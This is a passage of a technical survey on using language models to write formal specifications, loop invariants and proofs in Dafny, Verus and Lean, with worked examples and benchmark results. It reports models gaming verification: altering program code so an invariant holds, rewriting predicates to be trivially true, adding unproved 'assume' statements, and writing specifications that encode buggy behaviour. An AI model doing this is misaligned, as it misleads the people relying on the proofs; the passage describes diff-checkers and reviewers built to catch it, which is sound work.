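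Mutation can also find errors that experts overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4-generated specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that occur in both arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` corrects the specification by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

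Some mutated outputs are still correct because many tasks have several valid answers, so Lahiri measures the share of mutations that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject them all. A more serious limit is that the tests depend on somebody's interpretation of the request. If the user wanted the largest absolute value, but the reference outputs came from a program that finds the largest element, an incorrect specification that requires the largest element would pass every test.

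### Proving properties of the specification

A solver can check some properties of a specification for all inputs at once. One is that the precondition isn't contradictory, which a single example input establishes. Another is that every allowed input has some acceptable output. A verified program that always terminates proves this. Where only one answer should be right, the author can also prove that the specification allows only one, as *maximum.dfy* does:

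```dafny
lemma OneAnswer(s: seq<int>, x: int, y: int)
  requires x in s && forall j :: 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[j] <= x
  requires y in s && forall j :: 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[j] <= y
  ensures x == y
{}
```

Since `x` occurs in the list and nothing in the list exceeds `y`, x ≤ y. Swapping `x` and `y` in this argument gives y ≤ x. Without the `forall` conditions, the lemma would be false, because 5 and 7 would both qualify.

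Checking that a specification allows exactly one answer for each input rules out vagueness, but it doesn't show that the answer is the intended one. A specification that describes the smallest element would pass even if a different element was meant. The check doesn't apply to tasks such as finding a shortest route, where several answers may be equally good.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives examples of such errors in Lean, using the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One version omits the condition that the set is non-empty, so it is false for the same reason that `Largest` needs a precondition. Another swaps the quantifiers and becomes the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements. Trying to prove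 the false version would reveal the error, but the trivial version has a one-line proof, so a reader would notice the error only if such a short proof seemed suspicious.

### Comparing versions written separately

Clover, the 2023 system by Sun and colleagues, was an early attempt to check a specification without a reference. It makes six checks, comparing each pair among the code, the formal annotations and the plain-language description in both directions. In one check, Dafny verifies the code against the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another, and Clover tests whether the result matches the original.

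Clover's worked example also finds the largest element of an array. GPT-4 received the `requires` and `ensures` lines, with the method named `foo` to avoid revealing its purpose, and wrote a new loop. Clover then compared the new program's outputs with the original's. Without the `forall` clause, GPT-4 could have written a program that returned the first element, which would have made the comparison fail.

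On a set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six faulty programs in a human-written dataset. But it assumes that the description is precise enough to determine a single result, and many real requests are not that precise. Because one model did all the reconstruction, it could also misread an ambiguous description the same way each time.

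Using two models helps only if they work independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the numerical entry criteria of clinical trials into a Dafny predicate, while another wrote a method that had to agree with the predicate. When both models started from the same list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt and the specifications rejected every mutant. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the shared list left the models almost nothing to disagree about.

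Maji then had each model read the original text separately. The two versions agreed on 59.3% of documents when GPT-4.1 mini filled both roles, and on 34.4% when GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini filled them. The texts are probably less ambiguous than these figures suggest, because one prompt asked for the literal wording and the other for the clinical intent.

The specification's author also shouldn't rely on the program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a description and a C program without revealing whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Some of the resulting specifications were too weak to expose the bug, and others described the buggy behaviour as if the user had wanted it. For example, if a faulty `Largest` always returned the last element, a specification of the second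 kind would be `best == a[a.Length - 1]`. The program would verify, and it would return the correct answer on [5, 3, 7] because the largest element happens to be last. Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the description before it saw the code didn't fully solve the problem.

### Asking the user, or a second model

The input [5, 3, 7] can't show whether the user wants the largest element or the element with the largest absolute value, because both are 7. On [-9, 4], the answers are 4 and -9, so asking the user which output is right settles the question. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, automates this by generating several candidate programs, finding inputs on which they give different outputs, and asking the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with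 TiCoder.

The study was small and used short tasks. TiCoder also produces no question for the user if all the candidates share the same misunderstanding. Even so, asking the user is the only one of these checks that provides new information about intent.

Having a second model check a specification is cheaper than having a person do it, but less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge 191 of its own specifications, each of which had failed a concrete test. It marked 49 of them (26%) as correct. A different model might have caught more of the errors, since this one was reviewing its own work.

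In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation of a mathematical statement into Lean only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both approved it. A human expert confirmed 67 of a sample of 70 accepted translations. A pair of judges like this rarely accepts a bad translation, but it also rejects some good ones.

### How often model-written specifications are wrong

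In the main experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, agents specified 581 Codeforces problems in Verus. The agents could run the verifier on sample tests and had a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3 Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Some of the failed specifications lacked input assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Misunderstanding the problem explains only some of the failures, since GPT-5.3 Codex solved in Python 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly.

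Xie and colleagues found a similar gap when models worked without tools. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of their problems in one attempt but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct specification for 22.6%, far below its result in Agarwal and colleagues' study. The two studies used different problems and scoring, but access to documentation and the verifier probably explains much of Gemini's higher result in the Agarwal study.

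Getting a specification to compile is much easier than getting it to say what was meant. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, agents translate Python programs into Lean and state theorems about them. Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but a model judge estimated that their theorems covered only about 10% of what the reference theorems required.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same gap on 227 university-level mathematical statements. Their GPT-5.2 agent could search Lean's library and read compiler errors. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% also satisfied both judges. Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, from an earlier version of the paper. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but didn't satisfy both judges, and confirmed 54 as wrong. One mistranslated a claim about sets of matrices closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse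 of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix was a counterexample to the translated claim.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted for 83% of the statements. Two models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classed only 4 as errors, and most of the rest as mistakes by GPT-5.2. The textbooks are public, so these models may have seen the statements in training.

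This is what one would expect as translators improve and the judge stays the same. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

If m and f are both 10%, then 79% of rejections are real errors when e is 30%, but only 8% are when e is 1%. A judge whose m and f stay fixed therefore becomes a poor guide to the remaining errors as they become rarer.

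### When a translator corrects the error it should preserve

When models translate false statements into Lean, they tend to turn them into true ones. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a model make a false variant of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. The translator has changed the meaning of a false step if the translation is provable, and has introduced an error into a correct step if the translation is refutable.

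One false step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. For real numbers, x is about 1.46, so the condition is possible and the conclusion false. But Kimina, a model trained for such translations, declared x to be a natural number:

```lean
theorem false_step (x : ℕ) (given : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the condition. The theorem is provable because anything follows from an impossible condition. When the step had the correct value of 45, Kimina made x a real number. A contradictory `requires` clause in Dafny has the same effect. Any body verifies, but no caller can use the method. Asking for one value that satisfies the condition would have exposed the mistake.

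All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, did so most often on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. The test can't detect a change of meaning that doesn't affect whether the statement is true, so a low score doesn't show that a translator is faithful.

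Compiler feedback can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Faithful translations of these slips couldn't compile, so the repair loop corrected the mathematics despite a prompt to preserve errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, compiler feedback added 49 percentage points to the share of translations that compiled but only 27 to the share that passed the judges.

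For software, the author should therefore compare the specification with the original request again after the repair loop has produced a version that compiles.

### Intent formalization as a research programme

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for the general task of turning an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. He distinguishes it from translating a complete text into logic, because a user's request is usually incomplete. His specifications range from individual tests, through assertions that run with the program and contracts like Dafny's that hold for all inputs, to descriptions in specialised languages. These descriptions are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them.

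Lahiri proposes reserving full contracts for critical code. For most code, a few tests at the points where models interpret the request differently may be enough. Some evidence supports using less than a full contract. Postconditions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from large Java projects.

The main open problem is how to measure a specification's quality when only the user knows what it should say. Researchers also need to specify programs larger than a single function, keep specifications consistent as software changes, and work out which questions are worth asking the user. Users are more likely to check a few tests than a page of logic, but tests are only a partial specification and can't support a claim that a program is fully correct. A full specification can't support that claim either if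 nobody has compared it with the user's request.

### Is a specification easier to read than the code?

A common reply to these worries is that people need only read the specification, which is shorter and clearer than the program. This is true when a right answer is easier to recognise than to compute. A sorting program, for example, must produce output that is in order and contains the same elements as the input. The same specification applies to a ten-line sort and a heavily optimised parallel one, so a single review covers every later rewrite.

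The reply is weaker when the task is itself a list of rules. A tax table or a set of trial criteria has no shorter description, so the specification largely repeats the program. In VeriBench's introductory example, the program is Lean's built-in addition, and the preferred theorem, that the program returns `a + b`, is no easier to read than the code.

The benchmark by Xie and colleagues suggests that reading the specification instead of the program often saves little, since its median specification is 26 lines long and its median program is 33. Swamy's estimate of 5,000 lines of specification in a development of more than 100,000 lines exaggerates the saving, because the total includes proofs, which nobody needs to read to check correctness anyway.

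Short specifications can also be hard to judge. A missing clause is hard to notice because every line that is present may be right. At least two experts had reviewed each problem that Xie and colleagues' agent added to the benchmark, yet Post2Exe found that 7% of the postconditions it could run were too weak. Two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 that it couldn't run, and 10 of those 21 turned out to be incomplete.

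Reviewers therefore need examples alongside the formulas. Someone who can't read Dafny can still look at [5, 3, 7] and confirm that 7 should pass and that 5 and 100 shouldn't. If the specification accepts 100, that person can see the mistake without knowing which clause is missing.

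## Finding loop invariants and other proof annotations

After settling the specification and writing the program, an author still has to supply the proof annotations, which in Dafny or Verus are mostly loop invariants, helper assertions and lemmas. These are harder for models to write than the program itself. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) took 292 programs that had passed their tests and had GPT-5.5 annotate them for Why3, an auto-active verifier that can call several solvers. After two rounds of repair, 138 still didn't verify.

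Most of these failures were close. Of the 138, 62 had only one unproved goal and 110 had at most three, though even one leaves a program unverified. Programs with loops were verified less often than recursive ones (70 of 146, against 84 of 146). Yu and Martins attribute this to invariants. A recursive function often follows the structure of its specification, while a loop needs a statement that summarises everything it has done so far.

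### Summing the numbers from 1 to n

As with `Largest`, a loop invariant must be true at the start, preserved by every pass and strong enough to imply the postcondition. No algorithm can find such an invariant for every program, as *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) notes. This small method shows how a search can go:

```dafny
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: int)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
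  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    invariant i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

Without the two `invariant` lines, Dafny reports that "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path" because it has no information about what the loop did to `s`.

The usual first step is to replace `n` with `i` in the postcondition, because after i passes the method has added up the numbers from 1 to i. This gives s = i(i+1)/2. Both sides are 0 before the loop. Each pass adds i + 1 to s, and i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, so the loop preserves the equation.

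Dafny then reports the same error as before. When the loop ends, the verifier can use only two facts, i ≥ n and s = i(i+1)/2. For n = 3, these allow i = 5 and s = 15, but the postcondition requires s = 6. No run reaches that state, but the invariant doesn't exclude it. Adding `i <= n` to the invariant forces i to equal n when the loop ends, and the method verifies. The error message pointed to the formula for `s` both times, although the second missing fact was about `i`.

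Other guesses fail in different ways:

| Invariants | Problem | What Dafny fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing links `s` to `n` | The postcondition |
| `s == i*(i+1)/2` | `i` might exceed `n` | The postcondition |
| `s == i*(i+1)/2` and `i < n` | `i < n` is false at the start if n is 0, and false after the last pass | That `i < n` holds on entry, and that the loop maintains it |
| `i <= n` and `i == n ==> s == n*(n+1)/2` | Nothing constrains `s` before the last pass | That the loop maintains the claim about `s` |
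| `s == i*(i+1)/2` and `i <= n` | None | Nothing; the method verifies |

Writing `<` for `<=` makes the postcondition error disappear only because no state satisfies both `i < n` and `i ≥ n`, so the postcondition follows from a contradiction. The invariant in the fourth row is true in every run and strong enough to prove the postcondition when the loop ends, but it only restates the goal. *Quokka* (2025) describes models similarly proposing a correct invariant that is almost identical to the assertion they were supposed to break down.

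An almost correct invariant can be hard to fix even when the error message is specific. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a case in Verus where a model proposed the invariant `sum[0] <= i`. This is true after every pass, but the program hasn't set `sum[0]` when the loop begins, so it could have any value. Verus reported that the invariant wasn't satisfied before the loop. AutoVerus, an earlier proof-writing system, failed to fix this error in 16 attempts. ExVerus fixed it by having a model generate concrete counterexamples and change the invariant until it excluded them.

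### Guessing many candidates and discarding the wrong ones

An author doesn't have to guess exactly the right set. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, described a way to start with too many candidates and remove the bad ones. The Houdini algorithm inserts all the candidates, runs the verifier, deletes every candidate that the verifier can't establish, and repeats until none fails. Here it is on `Sum` with five candidates:

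| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s == i*(i+1)/2` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `i <= n` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `s == i` | Kept | Deleted | |
| `i == 0` | Deleted | | |
| `i < n` | Deleted | | |

The repetition matters because one false candidate can make another pass the check. While the verifier assumes `i == 0`, it checks only the first pass through the loop, after which `s` and `i` are both 1, so `s == i` holds. Once `i == 0` is removed, it also checks the second pass, after which `s` is 3 and `i` is 2, so `s == i` fails.

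The process must stop, since each round deletes at least one candidate. It also ends with the largest usable set. Donaldson, in *Invariant Generation Using Houdini*, gives the reason: if a group of candidates is inductive, meaning that it holds at the start and every pass preserves it, extra assumptions can't make its proof fail, so Houdini never deletes any of that group. (This supposes an ideal verifier. A real solver may time out on a true candidate and lose it.)

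Houdini can't create new candidates or combine two with "or". Given `i == 0` and `sum[0] <= i`, it would never produce `i == 0 || sum[0] <= i`, the kind of statement the ExVerus example needs. Flanagan and Leino generated their candidates from templates, such as comparing each integer field with −1, 0, 1 and other fields. This cut the number of warnings on three Java programs from 1,558 to 597, but such templates wouldn't contain i(i+1)/2.

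Language models are a better source of candidate invariants. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure that samples candidates from a model, runs Houdini on them, and prompts the model for a revised set if no adequate subset remains.

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) instead treats each guess as a sub-goal. In the paper's example, `x` starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass, and the task is to prove that it never equals 30. A model might first propose that `x` is even, which is true but doesn't exclude 30. Lemur then prompts the model for a stronger claim, gets "`x` is divisible by 4", checks that the goal follows from it, and proves it. GPT-4 consistently found this invariant even though the program contains no remainder operator. Lemur with GPT-4 solved 25 of 47 hard C programs, while two leading conventional verifiers solved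 one each.

The tool dafny-annotator, described on the Dafny project's blog, applies a similar search to Dafny programs. A language model proposes five annotations without saying where they belong. The tool tries each at every valid position, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats up to five times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model verified 15.7% of 83 test programs this way, and 50.6% after fine-tuning. The search may keep an annotation that is provable but doesn't help the proof. It also can't accept two invariants that can only be proved together, because it adds them one at a time.

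### Placing helper assertions where the proof breaks

Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Laurel*, found that invariants made up less than 0.5% of the lines in three large, real Dafny codebases, while assertions made up 4–11%. A helper assertion states an intermediate fact for the solver to prove and then use. It doesn't change what the program does.

*DAISY* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2025) gives an example with the sorted list [1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 23]. A method returns the range of positions that hold the value 10, and its postconditions imply that the range runs from 4 up to but not including 7. Dafny couldn't prove this from the postconditions and the three existing helper assertions. It succeeded once the paper's tool added two more: that 10 occurs within the returned range, and that any element just after the range exceeds 10. The program's original author had instead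 listed the values at positions 4 to 7. Either set works, probably because each makes the solver apply the general facts to the elements that matter.

Models often put an assertion in the wrong place, so Laurel works out the position from Dafny's error message. If a postcondition fails on one branch, for example, Laurel puts a placeholder at the end of that branch and asks the model to fill it in. It also gives the model examples of assertions from similar proofs in the same codebase. With GPT-4o and ten attempts, Laurel recovered 34.4% of 145 deleted assertions using the placeholder alone and 56.6% using both the placeholder and the examples. In one failure, the model called a function `inferArith`, but the codebase had only `inferArith1` and `inferArith2`, and neither appeared in the prompt.

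DAISY also has the model suggest positions, and tries these along with the positions from the error message. With Claude Opus 4.5, it repaired 86% of programs that lacked one necessary assertion but only 36% of those that lacked two. If success on each assertion were independent, the rate for two would be about 74%. Location explains much of the shortfall, since the rate rose to 65% when the model was told the original positions. Silva and colleagues also tested only some combinations of the suggested assertions, so they may have missed pairs that would have worked.

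### Inventing lemmas and inferring contracts

Sometimes the missing fact needs its own proof. One program from Yu and Martins finds the longest stretch of an array in which the values alternately rise and fall. The only goal left unproved was that the best length stays correct when the current stretch grows by one element. The proof needed the fact that removing the last element from an alternating stretch leaves a shorter alternating stretch, whose length the invariant already bounds. When Yu and Martins added lemmas for this by hand, the proof succeeded without any change to the program.

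A person sees this step at once, but the model has to identify it as something the solver needs, state it correctly and prove it. Tan built a system for Lean that searches for such steps explicitly. It splits a theorem into smaller statements, tries to prove each separately, and further splits any it can't prove. With the same model, the full system passed 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% for repairing whole proofs directly. On a larger benchmark, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

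When a program calls other functions, the proof also depends on their contracts. Houdini can infer these by guessing preconditions and postconditions for every function. It deletes a postcondition if the function's body doesn't establish it, and a precondition if some caller doesn't ensure it. Donaldson gives an example of two procedures that call each other. One adds 1 to `x` and 2 to `y`, and the other subtracts the same amounts. Houdini deletes the guess that `x` is even on entry, because the first procedure makes its call just after adding 1. It keeps the guess that `y` equals `2x` for both procedures, which is enough to prove that `y` is even whenever either one returns.

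A model can safely choose contracts for internal helper functions, because a wrong contract only makes a proof fail somewhere. But it must not change the contract of the function the user asked for. GPT-5.5 nearly always left that contract unchanged in the study by Yu and Martins, where a model judge flagged one of the 292 programs for added preconditions.

### DafnyPro

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) combined several of these methods. The system gives a model a Dafny program with its specification but no annotations, and allows ten attempts to return a version that verifies. Annotations may belong in many places, so the model writes out the whole program each time and could change the code as it does so.

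In one case, a loop that rearranges an array began with `b := a + 1`. The model added the invariant `a <= b <= n` and changed the assignment to `b := a` to make it hold. In the original program, the invariant is false at the start if `a` equals `n`, because `b` begins at `n + 1`. DafnyPro's diff-checker catches such changes. It strips out the annotations with Dafny's own parser and rejects the answer unless the remaining code is identical to the original program.

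If some invariants fail, DafnyPro's pruner deletes them and tries the rest, much as Houdini does. In one case, a model-written invariant described the value of a variable at the end of a loop, but the program assigned that value only after the loop. The postcondition didn't depend on this invariant, so deleting it completed the proof. If the proof still fails after pruning, DafnyPro restores the deleted invariants, since the proof may need a corrected version of one.

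The third component is a set of eight proof strategies that an expert wrote in plain language. The model receives them with its failed attempts and picks out the relevant ones. Three concern parts of arrays. An invariant might describe `a[..i]`, the first i elements, while the postcondition describes `a[..]`, the whole array. Even when i has reached the array's length, Dafny may not connect the two until the author adds `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];` after the loop. The other strategies are:

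- checking that variables' starting values satisfy the invariants
- making an invariant conditional when it fails in a boundary case
- simplifying an overcomplicated invariant
- asserting how a filtered set changes when the loop adds an element
- choosing a termination measure for recursion that treats negative and positive inputs differently

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DafnyPro verified 86.18% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. About 13 percentage points of the improvement over plain verifier feedback came from the method, with 9.97 (78 programs) from the stored strategies and 3.19 (25 programs) from pruning. Another 3.58 points (28 programs) came from repairing the benchmark. The scripts that originally removed the annotations had left 70 programs unable to compile, for instance by deleting only the first line of a multi-line invariant. The diff-checker only rejects answers, so it can't raise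 the score, but without it the 86% might include programs that the model had altered.

The strategies helped most, and none is specific to any one program. This suggests that the model often had the right invariants but lacked knowledge of what Dafny needed to use them. Newer models need less of this help on short programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side on 110 Dafny programs averaging 23 lines. The models had to write both the contracts and the proof annotations. They succeeded on 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt and 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. Helper assertions and lemmas, which 56% of the programs needed, still caused a disproportionate share of the difficulty.

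Repair also tends to leave unnecessary annotations behind. Faria and colleagues remove them by deleting one piece at a time and keeping each deletion if the program still verifies in no more time than before. *KVerus* (2026) reports a generated Verus proof of more than 100 lines that an expert later replaced with one of 34 lines.

### Annotations that models still miss

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes work with Claude on a doubly linked list in Verus, in which each element records the positions of the next and previous ones. The implementation stored the elements in an array and kept a separate record of free slots. Its invariant had twelve parts, because the links in both directions, the free slots and the abstract sequence the list represents all had to agree.

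Claude's early version contained 75 `assume` statements, each of which makes Verus accept a claim without proof. Further work reduced these to 11. All 11 concerned the same missing proof, that following the links a given number of times leads to the element at that position in the abstract sequence. Claude could not complete this proof with the lemmas it had available. It sometimes reasoned for hours, and the user had to point out things it had omitted.

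Quantifier triggers caused trouble throughout. A trigger is a pattern, such as `a[k]`, that prompts the solver to apply a `forall` fact. If the code doesn't specify one, Verus or its solver picks one that may not suit the proof. The solver may then never use a true invariant that is present in the file, and no message identifies the trigger as the cause.

Ghost state, which is data that exists only for the proof, was another source of errors. In Verus, `old(self)` always means the state when the function began. If a function allocates an element and then links it in, the proof needs a ghost copy of the list taken between those steps. Without it, Verus may report an error several lines later that doesn't mention the missing copy. Contracts for helper functions cause a related problem. When a helper can modify the list, Verus assumes that it may have changed every field, so the helper's postcondition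 must also list the fields that stay the same.

One data structure can't show how often models fail at this, and linked structures are an unusually hard test because changing one element can break a claim about the entire chain. Antoneac and colleagues cite VeriStruct, which verified 128 of 129 functions across eleven Rust data-structure modules. They also turned what they learned into reusable instructions for an agent, and report that the agent then wrote strong specifications with few assumptions.

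Proof attempts may also keep failing because the specification is incomplete. *KVerus* describes repeated attempts to prove that one operation in a concurrent memory-management system preserved its invariants. The operation's specification lacked two necessary conditions, so no annotations could have completed the proof.

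## Running the model against the verifier until the proof passes

Proofs of any length rarely pass at the first attempt, so nearly every system for writing verified code puts the model in a repair loop. Bursuc and colleagues used a simple version for their vericoding benchmark. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps where the program and proof should go:

```
prompt := instructions + file with gaps
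repeat up to k times:
    answer    := model(prompt)
    candidate := original file with the answer inserted in the gaps
    forbidden := constructs in the answer that skip the proof
    errors    := verifier(candidate)
    if forbidden and errors are both empty: return candidate
    prompt    := instructions + candidate + forbidden + errors
return failure
```

The loop rebuilds the candidate from the original file every time, so the model can't edit the specification. The limit k was 5 for most tasks and 10 for the hardest set. Each new prompt contains only the latest candidate and its errors, so the model may repeat an idea that failed two rounds earlier. Most later systems keep the whole conversation or a set of notes.

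### What each error tells the model

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts proof failures into postconditions, preconditions, safety, loop invariants and termination. Its table also includes compile errors and timeouts.

| Error | What the model learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or type error | The verifier hasn't tried to prove anything yet | How many proof failures the file contains |
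| Index out of bounds, or overflow | Which expression lacks a provable limit | Whether other claims about that expression hold |
| Invariant fails before the loop | The known starting values don't imply it | Whether to correct it, delete it or prove it earlier |
| Invariant fails after a pass | One pass doesn't provably preserve it | Whether it is false or needs another invariant beside it |
| Postcondition fails | The facts known at that return point are too weak | Whether the code or the annotations are at fault |
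| Precondition fails at a call | Which requirement the caller hasn't established | Whether the call is wrong or a fact is missing |
| Termination fails | The measure doesn't provably decrease | Whether the loop runs forever or the measure is wrong |
| Timeout | Where the solver ran out of time | Whether the claim is true |

The number of errors is a poor measure of progress, because one error can hide others. A file that doesn't compile has no proof failures, so Ma and colleagues give it the lowest partial score instead of the highest. Verus also doesn't check a loop's invariants if it finds a bounds error in the loop's body.

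Proof assistants give more detailed feedback. Aria, the system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), replays a Rocq proof up to the step that failed and returns the line, the error message and the goal still to prove. A tactic that never finishes produces no error, so Aria stops any tactic still running after 300 seconds and returns the goal it was working on.

### AutoVerus and phased repair

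Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoVerus*, designed a repair loop for GPT-4o when fewer than ten GitHub projects used Verus. They asked Verus's developers how they write proofs, and divided the work into three phases:

1. The model proposes five sets of loop invariants. AutoVerus discards any that change the program or don't compile, ranks the rest by how many functions verify and then by how few errors remain, and tries merging them.
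2. Four prompts each look for a common omission, such as an invariant that gives an array's length.
3. AutoVerus picks one error and sends it to a prompt written for that type of error. It fixes type errors first, then bounds and overflow errors, then invariants that fail before the loop. It keeps a repair that resolves the error without breaking any function that already verified.

Merging invariants from several candidate answers can complete a proof that no single answer contained. In one example, the best candidate lacked the invariant `N < 1000` and failed with an overflow, while another lacked the invariant for the array's length and failed with a bounds error. The proof passed with the merged invariants.

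A function that lists the first n Fibonacci numbers illustrates the third phase. The model's loop invariant said that the list's length was n, which is false before the loop, when the list holds two numbers. A repair deleted that invariant. Verus then reported that adding two elements might overflow. The next repair added a bound and, to justify it, a new lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. Verus now accepted the loop but not the lemma, so further rounds went into proving it.

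AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 small tasks, while GPT-4o prompted directly proved 67 with a larger budget. Newer agents mostly choose which error to fix, but some still receive advice matched to the error. *KVerus* retrieves guidance for the specific Verus error message. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), experts diagnose recurring failures and write procedures for later agents to use in handling them.

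### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, the probability for five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a 30% average includes easy tasks and hard ones. All three rows below average 30% on the first attempt:

| Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved within five attempts |
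|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 83% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 69% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% |

Repeated attempts help less when tasks vary more in difficulty, because a task that has already failed four times is probably one of the hard ones. Attempts at the same task can also share a mistake, such as relying on a library lemma that doesn't exist. A repair loop may make shared mistakes more likely because the model's earlier attempts remain in its context. In his 2026 MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao uses the term *context-induced anchoring* for an agent's tendency to extend a strategy it has started instead of reconsidering it.

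The verifier's error messages can help the model make its second attempt better than its first. Whether repairing a failed attempt works better than starting again therefore depends on how well the model uses those messages. In *AlgoVeri*, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well by starting again as by repairing.

### AxDafny

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) added a reviewer and a memory to the loop. A proposer model writes a complete Dafny file. Simple checks then look for missing contract clauses and forbidden constructs, and Dafny tries to verify the file. A reviewer model looks for cheating that the checks would miss, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true. If any stage rejects the file, the next prompt includes that attempt in full and notes on all the earlier ones. A model rewrites these notes after each round. AxDafny allows 20 attempts.

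The team tested it on 250 programming-competition problems translated into Dafny. The model received the original problem and a formal specification, and had to write the program and its proof. The baseline was a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

| Difficulty | Problems | Verified by GPT-5.5 in one attempt | Verified by AxDafny | Verified by AxDafny and passed the runtime tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13 | 75 | 32 |
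| Medium | 100 | 14 | 52 | 6 |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 14 | Not reported |

The success rate rose from 11.6% to 56.4%. If each attempt had an independent 11.6% chance of solving any given problem, twenty attempts would have solved more than 90% of the problems, so extra attempts must have achieved little on many of them. The comparison also doesn't show how much the feedback helped, because Breen and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.5 twenty separate attempts without it. AxDafny also verified more of the easy problems when GPT-5.5 used more reasoning, with 86 verified at the medium setting and 75 at the low one.

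The last column comes from compiling the verified programs to Python and running the competition's own tests. Of the 127 verified easy and medium programs, 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the model could choose a slow algorithm that was easy to prove correct. Dafny's sets and maps are also slower in Python than the native ones. Anyone who needs fast code must test its speed separately or include a limit in the specification.

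With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny also restored the missing annotations in 92.7% of DafnyBench's 782 programs, compared with 68.5% when the model had one attempt. DafnyPro had reached 86.2%, but with the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the gain on DafnyBench came in the first five rounds. On the competition problems, where the model also had to write the program, the success rate kept rising for more rounds.

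### Searching over partial programs and proofs

A repair loop follows one line of work at a time. Tree search keeps several unfinished versions and decides which to extend next. Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, applied it to Dafny and Rocq programs. Each node of their tree is a partial program, and the search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a node to extend.
2. Have the model add lines until the verifier can judge the result.
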